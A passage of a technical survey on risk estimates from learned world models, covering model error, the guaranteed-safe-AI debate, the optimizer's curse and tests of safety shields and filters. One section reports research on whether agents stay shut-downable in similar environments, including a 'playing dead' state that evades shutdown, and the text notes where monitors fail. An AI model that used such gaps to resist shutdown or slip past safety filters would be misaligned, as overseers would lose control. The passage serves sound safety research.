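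If the candidates may all be wrong, the analyst can at least include the chance of that in the estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper on the risk of global catastrophes, do this with a standard identity. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the event that the argument behind the risk estimate is sound. Then

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

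A safety report provides only $P(X\mid A)$. Suppose an overseer gives 99% weight to a model with a risk of one in a million, and 1% to the possibility that this model is wrong and the risk is one in a hundred. The total is

$$0.99\times0.000001+0.01\times0.01\approx0.0001.$$

The risk is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the model's estimate of one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the model is wrong. Improving the model until its estimate is one in a billion would barely change the total. If the model's estimate were 10%, the same doubt would hardly matter. Doubt about a model could in principle also lower the risk, but an estimate of one in a million can fall by at most one in a million.

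As evidence of how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. In hospitals, where mistakes can be fatal, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dose error. Both figures make an error rate of one in a million look implausible for risk models, although neither figure measures that rate.

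The paper's historical cases are real, but some of its details are wrong. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter (misnamed "Observer" in the paper) in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Biologists counted 48 human chromosomes instead of 46 for more than 30 years. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had overlooked a reaction of lithium-7. The paper's account of the physics is partly wrong, since neutrons split the lithium-7, which didn't decay, and most of the energy came from the fission of uranium.

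Ord and colleagues' account of Lord Kelvin, who put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, needs a larger correction. Kelvin's main mistake was to model the Earth as a solid that only conducts heat. A critic could find this mistake with the physics of the day, and in 1895 the engineer John Perry pointed out that the Earth could be far older if heat moved through its interior by convection. Ord and colleagues instead blame radioactive heat, which nobody knew about at the time, and so classify the error as a failure of theory.

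The closest parallel to a modern safety case is a report on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York. Physicists put the risk that it would create a planet-destroying form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that a one-in-10,000 chance of error per step gives a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. The report did contain a flaw, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety even though nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction. The accelerator had run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this in 2005. Their corrected limit was lower, at one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

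The method is also weakest here, because someone has to choose $P(X\mid\text{not }A)$, and there is rarely any data for it. If the overseer in the example replaces one in a hundred with one in ten thousand, the total falls from a hundred in a million to two in a million. The identity shows that the trusted model's estimate is not the risk, but it doesn't supply a better number. It is most useful for rejecting extreme claims. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a CERN physicist spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning is so much larger that this number has no practical effect on the total.

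Tests can reduce the weight of a pessimistic model if failures are survivable. In the example, 300 runs without a failure reduce the 1% weight to about 0.05%, and the total risk to about six in a million. A second safety argument also helps. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, independently of each other, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. But if both rely on the same data or theory, that chance can be close to 1%.

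### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

An approach called guaranteed safe AI depends on whether a world model can support a safety guarantee. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) define the approach by three components: a world model, a mathematical specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks whether an AI system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. They consider testing alone insufficient because tests can miss serious failures.

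They reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Their simple example has the same form as Lobel and Parr's bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, a policy that is provably safe in it for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This requires $\varepsilon$ to bound the chance of an error at each step given that none has happened yet. If $\varepsilon$ bounds only the overall chance at each step, the errors may be correlated so that no two ever happen in the same run, and the guarantee drops to $1-n\varepsilon$. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, an accurate world model must be possible. That seems right, but such a model might exist only inside the AI system, where no one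 can audit it.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers proved properties of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but not that the landing would succeed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Dickson also doubts that anyone could build the models needed for the most serious threats. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single minimal cell covered 20 minutes of the cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data to initialise such a model are also missing. A multi-year project at Google mapped one millionth of a human brain.

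Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who developed a widely used software-testing library, argues more generally in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof that relies on a world model leaves the problem unsolved, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time examining specific threats directly.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The model has to be sound, meaning that everything it implies is true, but it doesn't have to be exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be sound without predicting the exact temperature. The sets of models in the section on shared errors work the same way. Ammann argues that one could show that a virus can't infect people without simulating a body, by checking each viral protein against each protein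 on the surface of human cells and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it enter. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

The example shows how hard it is to establish soundness. Dickson had already mentioned that a DNA sequence can also do harm if someone inserts it directly into a cell's genome. A model that covers only entry through the cell surface omits that route, just as a learned model may omit a transition. Ammann's further safeguard is a monitor that switches to a backup controller when observations depart from the model. This works if the departure is observable before the harm occurs.

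In the comments on Ammann's post, a critic who had attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted called the proposal "vaporware" and the claim that anyone could build sound models with non-vacuous bounds "risible". The critic also complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but advanced AI in general when they discuss importance. Ammann does limit the scope, saying that the approach suits power grids and supply chains but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. Other advocates deny that they promise perfection. Martinez Suñe points out that the specification can allow some probability of harm. In a comment on Dickson's post, a defender adds that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones that can be verified.

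The largest test of the approach so far is a programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with a budget of £59 million according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could control valuable physical systems under mathematical guarantees. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that in November 2025 the programme cancelled a planned competition to develop specialised AI for this work, because general-purpose models were likely to acquire the necessary abilities anyway. The leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall.

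In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million has moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. International agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and richer physical systems will follow as the tools mature. The programme, which ends in 2027, still funds the disputed part of the research, in which teams are developing a mathematical language for sound models of many domains, according to ARIA's *Funded projects* page.

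The new focus is on the area where even the critics expect formal methods to work. In an earlier American programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew. A program's environment is also much easier to model than a street or a human body. But one commenter on Dickson's post notes that although engineers can prove that a program resists attacks, they would need a model of every outside server it might contact to prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in one of them.

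## Plans chosen because the model underestimates their risk

Suppose an agent compares 100 plans, each with a true risk of 1%, and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk. The model's estimates are unbiased, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The lowest of 100 such errors averages 2.5 standard deviations below zero, so the chosen plan's estimated risk averages about 0.25%, a quarter of its true risk.

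*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. It shows that people who pick the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if no estimate is biased. The choice creates the bias, because a plan is more likely to be chosen if its error makes it look better than it is.

The effect gets weaker when the options really differ. In Smith and Winkler's example, there are three options and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the winner's estimate is 0.85 too high on average. If their true values lie one standard deviation apart, the excess is 0.54, and at three standard deviations it is 0.07. (These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The original paper had 0.22 and 0.00 for the last two.)

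Comparing more plans strengthens this effect. With 1,000 plans instead of 100, the lowest estimate averages 0.03%. Planners that search with a world model compare plans quickly. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for simulated cars that scores 135 candidate manoeuvres in each of two rounds, ten times a second.

If the errors are perfectly correlated across plans, there is no selection effect. All 100 estimates are off by the same amount, so the lowest one averages 1%. The shared error still puts every estimate below 0.7% about one time in six. If the errors of any two plans have a correlation of $\rho$, the selection effect is $0.75\sqrt{1-\rho}$ percentage points, which is still 0.53 points when $\rho = 0.5$.

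In this example the agent's choice doesn't affect its risk, because all the plans are equally risky, but the choice does increase its risk if the worse plans also have noisier estimates. Suppose the agent has one familiar plan, whose risk it knows to be exactly 1%, and 100 untried plans, each with a true risk of 2% and an estimation error with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. The lowest estimate among the untried plans averages 0.5%. The agent picks an untried plan 99% of the time, which doubles its risk from 1% to 2%. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) describes the same problem for an agent that learns from a fixed set of data, which may choose an action just because the data contain so few trials of it.

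### Limits that still hold after the choice

A bound that holds at every state and action also covers the chosen plan, whose risk, by Lobel and Parr's argument, exceeds the lowest achievable risk by at most twice the bound. The argument also shows which errors matter. The chosen plan's estimate is no higher than the best plan's, so

$$h(\text{chosen})-h(\text{best})\;\le\;\big[h(\text{chosen})-\hat h(\text{chosen})\big]+\big[\hat h(\text{best})-h(\text{best})\big].$$

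Qu and colleagues point out that only two plans' errors appear here, and they also take averages. If the estimate for each fixed plan is unbiased, the second bracket averages zero, so on average the model underestimates the chosen plan's risk by at least as much as the choice adds to the risk. With the untried plans, the choice adds about 1 percentage point, and the model underestimates the chosen plan's risk by about 1.5 points.

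A confidence limit calculated for a single plan is unreliable if the plan was chosen for its low estimate. In the first example, a 95% upper limit is the estimate plus 0.49 percentage points. For the plan with the lowest of 100 estimates, this limit is correct only 0.6% of the time. As with 100 events in a log, the analyst can correct for this by using a 99.95% limit for each plan, which raises the margin to 0.99 percentage points. For a million plans, the margin would be 1.6 percentage points, provided the errors are still normal that far out in the tail.

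*Inference on Winners* develops confidence intervals that account for the selection. Another option is to re-estimate the chosen plan's risk from data that were not used to choose it. Both methods remove the bias from selection, but neither corrects a mistaken assumption that every estimate shares.

The model may also rank two plans in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that this is almost unavoidable when the agent can vary its action probabilities continuously. At least one policy will be better than another in the model but worse in reality, unless the model ranks all policies correctly or all policies are equally good in either the model or reality. This holds even if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies.

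The theorem sets no minimum size for the reversal, and many reversals are harmless. If no estimate is off by more than $e$, one plan can't be better than another by more than $e$ in the model and worse by more than $e$ in reality. For a total variation distance of 0.001 per step and a horizon of 20 steps, $e$ is 2 percentage points. For discounted rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the paper's rule of thumb is that reversals larger than $r$ are impossible if $1/(1-\gamma)$ is below $\sqrt{r/\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error per step.

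### Average error and the coverage of the training data

Developers can rarely bound a neural model's error at every state and action. They usually measure its average error on data like the training data, but a planner may then take the agent to states unlike that data.

Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, states the simulation lemma with an average over the states and actions that the policy itself visits. Let $\varepsilon(s,a)$ be the total variation distance at one state and action. For the risk over $H$ steps, the same reasoning gives

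$$|\hat h_H-h_H|\;\le\;H\,\mathbb E_{\text{policy}}\big[\varepsilon(s,a)\big].$$

Now let the coverage factor $C$ be the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between the share of steps the policy spends there and the share in the data. The average error over the policy's visits is at most $C$ times the average over the data, $\bar\varepsilon$, so

$$|\hat h_H-h_H|\;\le\;H\,C\,\bar\varepsilon.$$

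Suppose the model's average error on the data is 0.001 per step and a plan lasts 20 steps. If the plan visits states as often as they appear in the data, the estimated probability of an unsafe outcome is off by at most 2 percentage points. If it visits some states 50 times as often, the bound rises to $20\times50\times0.001=1$, which is useless because an error in a probability can never exceed 1.

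The worst case can occur. Suppose a plan crosses a bridge in one of its 20 steps, but only one step in 1,000 of the data is a crossing, so the coverage factor is 50. The bridge always collapses, but the model predicts a safe crossing and is exactly right everywhere else. Its average error is 0.001, yet it estimates the plan's risk as 0 when the true risk is 1. A long log would contain many collapses, and a good learning algorithm would learn to predict them, but a low average error alone doesn't rule out this case.

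An analyst can calculate $C$ from the model's own visits, because the exact error formula holds for the visits of either chain. If the plan visits a state that is not in the data, $C$ is infinite. Searching for plans with low estimated risk tends to raise $C$. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) notes that any optimiser can do this, because it keeps returning to action sequences with favourable errors, and those errors may be rare in the data.

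A small model error can lead a planner to choose an unsafe plan, as an example in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018) shows. An agent has to pass a row of obstacles through a single gate, and its run ends if it hits an obstacle. A model that puts the gate in the wrong place is wrong about only two state-action pairs, however large the map is. But a planner that uses this model steers the agent toward the false gate and into an obstacle on every run.

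*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) combines a model's error on the training data with how far the planner departs from the policy that collected the data. A model passes the resulting test for use in planning only if no fixed action appears to beat the planner by more than a set tolerance.

Search doesn't always exploit a model's errors strongly. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. The paper attributes this to the planner looking only a short way ahead and replanning at every step. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tested whether predicted rewards are more optimistic when the planner follows the model's gradients. At the shortest horizon, predicted rewards exceeded actual ones by 2.05 to 2.19 for all the planners tested. The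 paper attributes this gap to how the value estimate was trained, so the gap isn't evidence that the planners selected plans with overestimated rewards.

### What the training loss measures

Jiang (2024) notes that a world model's error in theory grows only in proportion to the horizon, which is about the best that any method trained on single steps can do. World models nevertheless have a reputation for errors that compound over long runs. Jiang suspects that the problem is the single-step error, because many developers don't minimise the kind of error that the theory requires.

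The theory assumes a model that outputs probabilities and is trained to maximise the probability of the observed next states. This training makes the Kullback-Leibler divergence small, which limits the total variation distance by Pinsker's inequality. Guaranteeing an average distance of 0.001 this way requires an average divergence below 0.000002 nats. Many neural models instead predict a single next state and are trained to minimise its distance from the observed one, for instance in pixel values. Two different predictions of this kind have a total variation distance of 1, however close they are.

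Small position errors have little effect on the estimated risk if the risk changes smoothly with position. If it changes by at most $L$ per metre, an average position error of $d$ metres along the policy's path of $H$ steps shifts the estimated risk by at most $HLd$. The smoothness assumption is reasonable in the middle of a table but not at its edge, where one centimetre can separate a safe outcome from a fall.

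Some methods, such as DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero, replay the recorded actions in the model and compare only the predicted rewards, not the predicted states, with the recorded ones. Jiang gives a counterexample showing that this comparison can favour a wrong model over the true one, and it also works with crashes in place of rewards. A car reaches a fork where an obstacle blocks the left or the right lane with equal probability. In the training data, the car picks a lane at random. The true model draws a new position for the obstacle, so its predictions are wrong half the time and its mean squared error is 1/2. A wrong model in which either lane always causes "half a crash" has an error of only 1/4, so training selects it. For a driver who sees the obstacle and avoids it, the wrong model predicts a 50% risk of a crash, when the true risk is 0.

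In Jiang's other counterexample, the environment is deterministic. The model predicts the reward correctly for every sequence of moves except one, where it predicts 100 instead of 0. With two possible moves at each of 20 steps, randomly chosen moves produce this sequence about once in a million runs, but a planner that maximises the predicted reward picks it every time. The coverage factor is only 2. A method that also checked the predicted states would find the mistake quickly.

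### Shutdown in a similar environment

An agent may also choose a new policy when its environment changes. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether agents that let themselves be shut down in one environment still do so in a similar one. They model shutdown as a set of states that the agent can't leave.

Suppose that in the first environment every policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum reaches shutdown in at most $N$ steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of the optimum reaches shutdown in at most $N+1$ steps on average. The theorem covers all such policies, so it holds for whichever one the agent chooses.

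The agent has to be nearly optimal for a reward function that the analyst knows. Gunter and colleagues measure similarity with a bisimulation metric, under which two states are close if they have similar rewards and each action leads from them to similar states. The two environments therefore don't need to have the same states, but the new one must not contain any other state that closely resembles shutdown.

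Without this last condition the theorem is false. Gunter and colleagues construct an environment with a "playing dead" state, in which the agent gets almost no reward and can escape with a tiny probability per step. It is almost indistinguishable from shutdown in the metric, but the agent eventually leaves it. As in Chatterjee's two-state example, a tiny transition probability changes what happens in the long run. (The construction redirects every path to shutdown into the imitation, so no policy could shut down even if the agent preferred to. It shows the danger of a faulty off-switch more than a danger in the agent's choice.)

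The theorem guarantees that some degree of similarity is enough, but Gunter and colleagues warn that the required degree may be too strict to be practical. Shutdown within a finite average time is also a weak form of safety. Adding a 1-in-1,000 chance of shutdown to every step makes any environment meet the definition with $N=1{,}000$, but the agent can still do harm or resist shutdown in the meantime.

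A second theorem applies to a fixed policy whose action probabilities change smoothly with its input, such as a language model's. It bounds how fast the probability of not shutting down can rise as the inputs and transitions change. The theorem doesn't require a reward function, but it doesn't cover an agent that chooses a new policy for the new environment.

### Penalties for uncertain predictions

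The most common remedy is to make uncertain plans look worse. Suppose each plan has a margin $m$ such that its true risk is within $m$ of the estimate, and the agent picks the plan with the lowest sum of estimate and margin. Then

$$h(\text{chosen})\le\hat h(\text{chosen})+m(\text{chosen})\le\hat h(\text{best})+m(\text{best})\le h(\text{best})+2\,m(\text{best}).$$

The result depends only on the best plan's margin, so the agent's ignorance about the bad plans no longer affects it. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* develops this idea for sequential decisions. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states the result as a loss of at most twice the total uncertainty along the best policy's path.

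In the example with the familiar plan, the untried plans need a margin of 2 percentage points. The lowest upper limit among them then averages 2.5%, so the agent usually stays with the familiar plan and its 1% risk. But the agent would almost always reject an untried plan with a true risk of only 0.1%, because its upper limit would be about 2.1%.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this drawback with a choice between two arms. The data cover only the first arm, which gives a reward half the time. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent picks that arm forever, even if the other always gives a reward. The paper instead proposes an agent that averages over plausible models and can change its behaviour as it learns. This agent tries the unknown arm briefly and then settles on the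 better one, so it loses little if the unknown arm is worse. Trying the unknown arm is sensible when a bad trial loses one reward, but not when it could be fatal.

Two well-known methods apply the penalty inside the model. MOPO subtracts from the reward wherever the model is uncertain, and MOReL ends the run at very uncertain transitions. Developers often measure uncertainty by training several models and comparing their predictions. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that poor uncertainty estimates often make the resulting policy worse. Models trained on the same data can also share an error, and the penalty is then small because their predictions agree, even though they are wrong.

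Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards what the analyst expected beforehand, and pulls noisier estimates further. If the analyst expects plans to have risks of about 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, an estimate of 0.25% with the error from the first example becomes 0.93%. If the prior and the error distribution are right, the corrected estimate is unbiased even for the chosen plan, but it is an average, so the plan's true risk can be higher.

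Better data reduce the error itself. Qu and colleagues use weak drivers and deliberate disturbances to cause crashes in simulation, so that the training data cover many of the mistakes a planner might consider. The algorithm in Jiang's 2018 paper repairs a model by running the chosen policy in the real environment. If the policy does worse than predicted, the model must be wrong somewhere the policy goes, and the algorithm replaces the model's transition probabilities there with observed frequencies. The number of runs depends on how many transitions are badly wrong, not on the size of the environment. However, the agent discovers a dangerous error by experiencing the failure that the model didn't predict.

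## Experiments with learned neural world models

Developers can rarely check whether a large neural network meets the conditions of the proved bounds. Experiments can still measure how often robots and game-playing agents have accidents when a neural world model checks their actions. These experiments provide much less evidence about the accuracy of the estimated risk, because researchers usually count accidents without comparing the total with a prediction.

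### From camera images to an estimated risk

Most of the experiments below use DreamerV3, the world model behind the 2023 shield. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) describes its main parts. At each step, an encoder compresses the camera image into a short code. A recurrent network keeps a memory of earlier codes and actions. The code and the memory form the internal (latent) state. Another network predicts the next code from the memory alone, before the next image arrives. Training makes this prediction agree with the code the encoder then produces from that image. Further networks learn to reconstruct the image from the internal state and to predict rewards and safety violations.

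To predict future steps, the model uses its own predicted codes in place of codes from real images. The shield uses many such runs to estimate the risk of an unsafe outcome.

Other filters calculate a safety value instead. A classifier gives each internal state $z$ a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the state is unsafe. The safety value is

$$V(z)=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{t\ge 0}\,\ell(z_t),$$

the lowest margin in a run that starts from $z$ and follows the policy that keeps this minimum as high as possible. If the value is negative, no policy can avoid failure in the model. The filter lets the agent act as long as the predicted next state has a value above a small threshold, and otherwise hands control to a backup policy.

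A safety value of 0.15 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of failure, so an experiment that reports only safety values can't measure the error in a predicted probability of an unsafe outcome.

### Shields that simulate the next steps

RECREG comes in versions for small environments, where the model is a table of transition frequencies, and in a neural version. The small environments allow a comparison that neural experiments rarely offer, because the same shield can also run with the true transition probabilities. In a simplified Pacman game with 8,124 states, the agent has to avoid a ghost for up to 100 steps with a probability of 99%, and it scores 1 for eating a piece of food. Goodall and Belardinelli report these averages over the last 100 episodes of ten training runs:

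| Source of the shield's risk estimate | Episodes without a violation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| True transition probabilities | 99.7% | 0.995 |
| Learned transition table | 98.4% | 0.063 |
| Direct estimate from experience, without a model | 89.4% | 0.912 |

Using the learned table eliminated nearly all of the agent's score, and the agent still fell slightly short of the required safety level. The version without a model broke the rule in about 11% of episodes, compared with a limit of 1%.

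Goodall and Belardinelli tested both learned versions of the shield on nine tasks, and 8 of the 18 average results in their tables fall below the required level. Their claim that the shield met that level in almost all cases is therefore generous. Several of the 8 come from one environment, for which the appendix gives a required level of 97.5% instead of 99%. With that figure, 4 of the 18 fall short.

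None of the runs could have met the conditions of RECREG's theorem on learned models. Even in the smallest environment, which has 20 states and two actions, the theorem requires more than a billion visits to each state-action pair at the tolerance and horizon used. That would take over a year at the fastest speed reported for the model-based version, and the experiments lasted from minutes to hours. The shield still kept 98.5% of episodes safe in this environment, above the required 96%. The worst-case condition was therefore far stricter than necessary here, but the result doesn't test the theorem.

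The neural version uses DreamerV3 and doesn't add memory states for rules such as Seaquest's 30-step limit, so the network's own memory has to keep track of when the submarine picked up a diver. Goodall and Belardinelli also tested this version in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a vehicle has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The table compares its results with those of plain DreamerV3, averaged over five training runs.

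| Task | Violations per 10,000 steps, no shield | With RECREG | Score, no shield | With RECREG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, oxygen, enemies and surfacing | 5.3 | 4.4 | 2,440 | 3,140 |
| Seaquest, 30-step limit | 17.9 | 2.5 | 2,440 | 2,700 |
| Safety Gym, PointGoal1 | 562 | 50 | 22.2 | 17.3 |
| Safety Gym, PointGoal2 | 1,880 | 213 | 20.6 | 7.9 |
| Safety Gym, CarGoal1 | 836 | 37 | 17.4 | 7.6 |

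The shield reduced violations by a factor of 7 to 23, except under the first Seaquest rule, which good players mostly follow anyway. In Safety Gym, it also greatly lowered the score. An earlier shield by the same authors had slightly fewer violations than RECREG on four of the five tasks, but the differences are within the margins of error.

The settings fall well short of what the theory requires. The shield accepted an action if at most 5 of 512 imagined runs contained a violation, which is an estimated risk of about 1%. The margin for error that the proof requires was also 1%, so the shield should have accepted only actions with no imagined violations. The proof also requires about 106,000 imagined runs per check instead of 512. Over the 1,000 steps of a Safety Gym episode, a permitted risk of 1% per step adds up to a bound of 10, which guarantees nothing about the whole episode because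 a probability can't exceed 1.

These experiments counted violations but did not measure the error in the estimated risk. In PointGoal1, the vehicle spent about 5 of every 1,000 steps in a hazard. The model may have underestimated the risk of actions the shield accepted, or its estimates may have been accurate and the backup policy may have driven into hazards after the shield rejected an action. To find out, researchers would have to let the vehicle take an accepted action and then hand control to the backup policy for the next 30 steps, because the shield estimates the risk of that sequence. They could then compare the estimates with the share of these trials that ended in a hazard.

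### Treating uncertain predictions as unsafe

A world model can make a dangerous situation look safe because its training data contained no examples of it. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car whose training data contain no run that enters a forbidden area. When the car's actions would take it into that area, the model instead predicts that the car jumps to a safe position elsewhere.

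The filter UNISafe treats uncertain predictions as failures. It trains several networks to predict the next internal state, each as a normal distribution. It measures their disagreement as the entropy of their combined prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions, using the Rényi entropy of order two. If the environment itself is random, every network predicts a wide spread, but the measured disagreement stays near zero as long as their predictions match. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter counts the transition as unsafe, so the safety value also reflects whether the agent can avoid such transitions.

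Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, a method that uses past scores to set a limit for new ones. Suppose an engineer has 99 recorded runs that were not used for training. The engineer scores each run by the level of disagreement that only 10% of its steps exceed, and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest of the 99 scores. If a new run comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all 100. There is therefore at least a 95% probability that at most 10% of the new run's steps exceed the threshold. This holds however the scores are distributed.

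This guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not the number of dangerous transitions the filter misses, since the networks may agree on a wrong prediction. It also assumes that new runs resemble the recorded ones, which may not hold because the filter changes how the robot behaves.

The car experiment comes closest to measuring the error of a safety prediction, although it tests yes-or-no verdicts rather than probabilities. Seo and colleagues knew the car's exact equations, so they could calculate which states were truly unsafe. After training on 1,000 safe runs, UNISafe correctly classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. When they raised the threshold by 0.3, it identified only 43% of the unsafe states. A method that checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar identified 56%, because a model tends to predict familiar-looking states even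 in unfamiliar situations.

In the second experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each filter was tested on 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% |
| Safety value without an uncertainty test | 30% | 1% | 68% |
| Simpler uncertainty measure (variance of the predictions) | 18% | 28% | 54% |
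| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 72% |

The simpler measure had a slightly lower failure rate than UNISafe, although Seo and colleagues write that UNISafe's was the lowest. The difference could be due to chance. UNISafe's advantage was that it completed many more tasks. Even with the filter, which took control in 38% of steps, one run in five failed.

Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, with a model trained on 720 runs, 90 of them failures. They replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the filter that had no uncertainty test. Like the block experiment, this one counted only failures. They say their statistical guarantee covers the detection of unfamiliar transitions, not the safety of the whole system.

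### Measuring the model's error while the robot acts

*When World Models Lie* gives an example of networks agreeing on a shared error. A simulated car entered a slippery zone, which was absent from the 1,500 training runs, and went 1.5 times as fast. The disagreement among the networks in one filter, UNISafe, hardly changed and stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. A second filter, ACoFi, compares the safety value with its training target. Its score stayed at zero for several steps after the car began to slip, because the value and the target came from the same wrong model.

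The paper's own filter compares each predicted internal state with the state that the encoder infers from the next image. The distance between them, the observed error, rose sharply as soon as the car started to slip. The filter then searches a ball around the next predicted state for the lowest safety value and acts on that value.

Adaptive conformal inference sets the ball's radius to a percentile of past errors and adjusts that percentile as the robot acts. In the robot-arm experiments, the target was for 20% of errors to fall outside the ball. The percentile rises by 4 points after each error outside the ball and falls by 1 point after each error inside it. It can therefore stay level in the long run only if one error in five falls outside, whatever process produces the errors. The filter also sets a maximum radius, based on earlier runs, so that the search doesn't consider states that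 make no physical sense.

The paper's theorem combines the two steps, but its guarantee is weak for the settings used on the real robot. For a ten-second run at 15 steps per second, it guarantees with 75% confidence that at most 56% of errors fall outside the ball. For runs shorter than about two seconds, it guarantees nothing. The theorem also covers only errors in the internal state, not the risk. Even if the ball contains the correct state, the safety value for that state may be wrong because it was learned inside the same model. The paper acknowledges that the method is reactive and offers no formal safety guarantee. It also acknowledges that the theorem's assumption can fail because the earlier runs may not include the filter's recovery actions.

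In a simulated task, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With an undisturbed model, the new filter had the fewest failures. The researchers then disturbed the model by changing the length of its time steps or delaying its images. UNISafe now had the fewest failures, but it often left the task unfinished because disagreement among its networks led it to classify too many states as unfamiliar. Such disagreement had raised no alarm for the slippery car.

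The researchers tested four filters on a real robot arm throwing a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful runs with each filter under each of three conditions, 480 runs in all. When the images arrived 10 steps late, about two thirds of a second, the new filter rescued twice as many failed runs as the next best. But with only 20 failed runs per filter in each condition, even a filter that rescued all of them could have a true failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. The study counted rescues and failures, and the filters don't output probabilities to compare with those counts.

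### From a simple drone model to a detailed one

*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) studies how a policy's risk changes when it moves from an inaccurate model to a better one. Both models are sets of equations for a drone, not neural networks, but the simpler one plays the role of a flawed world model. In the simpler model, the drone reaches any commanded tilt instantly. In the detailed model, a controller must turn the drone, and its tilt lags behind the command.

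Suppose the policy's risk in the simple model is at most $\delta$. Rabiei and colleagues prove that its risk in the detailed model is at most

$$\delta+\frac{L\,(e_0+\beta D)}{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $e_0$ is the initial difference between the actual and the commanded tilt, and $D$ limits the total change in the commands over the run. With a smaller $\alpha$, the controller removes old errors faster, and new commands add less error when $\beta$ is smaller. The constant $L$ converts an error in tilt into total variation distance. The proof adds up the distances at all steps, as in the linear bound $H\varepsilon$.

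In the experiment, the drone had to fly to a point on the edge of a forbidden region. Rabiei and colleagues tested controllers of different strength and damping, each with 100 starting conditions. Failures occurred only with weak and poorly damped controllers, which also had the largest tracking errors.

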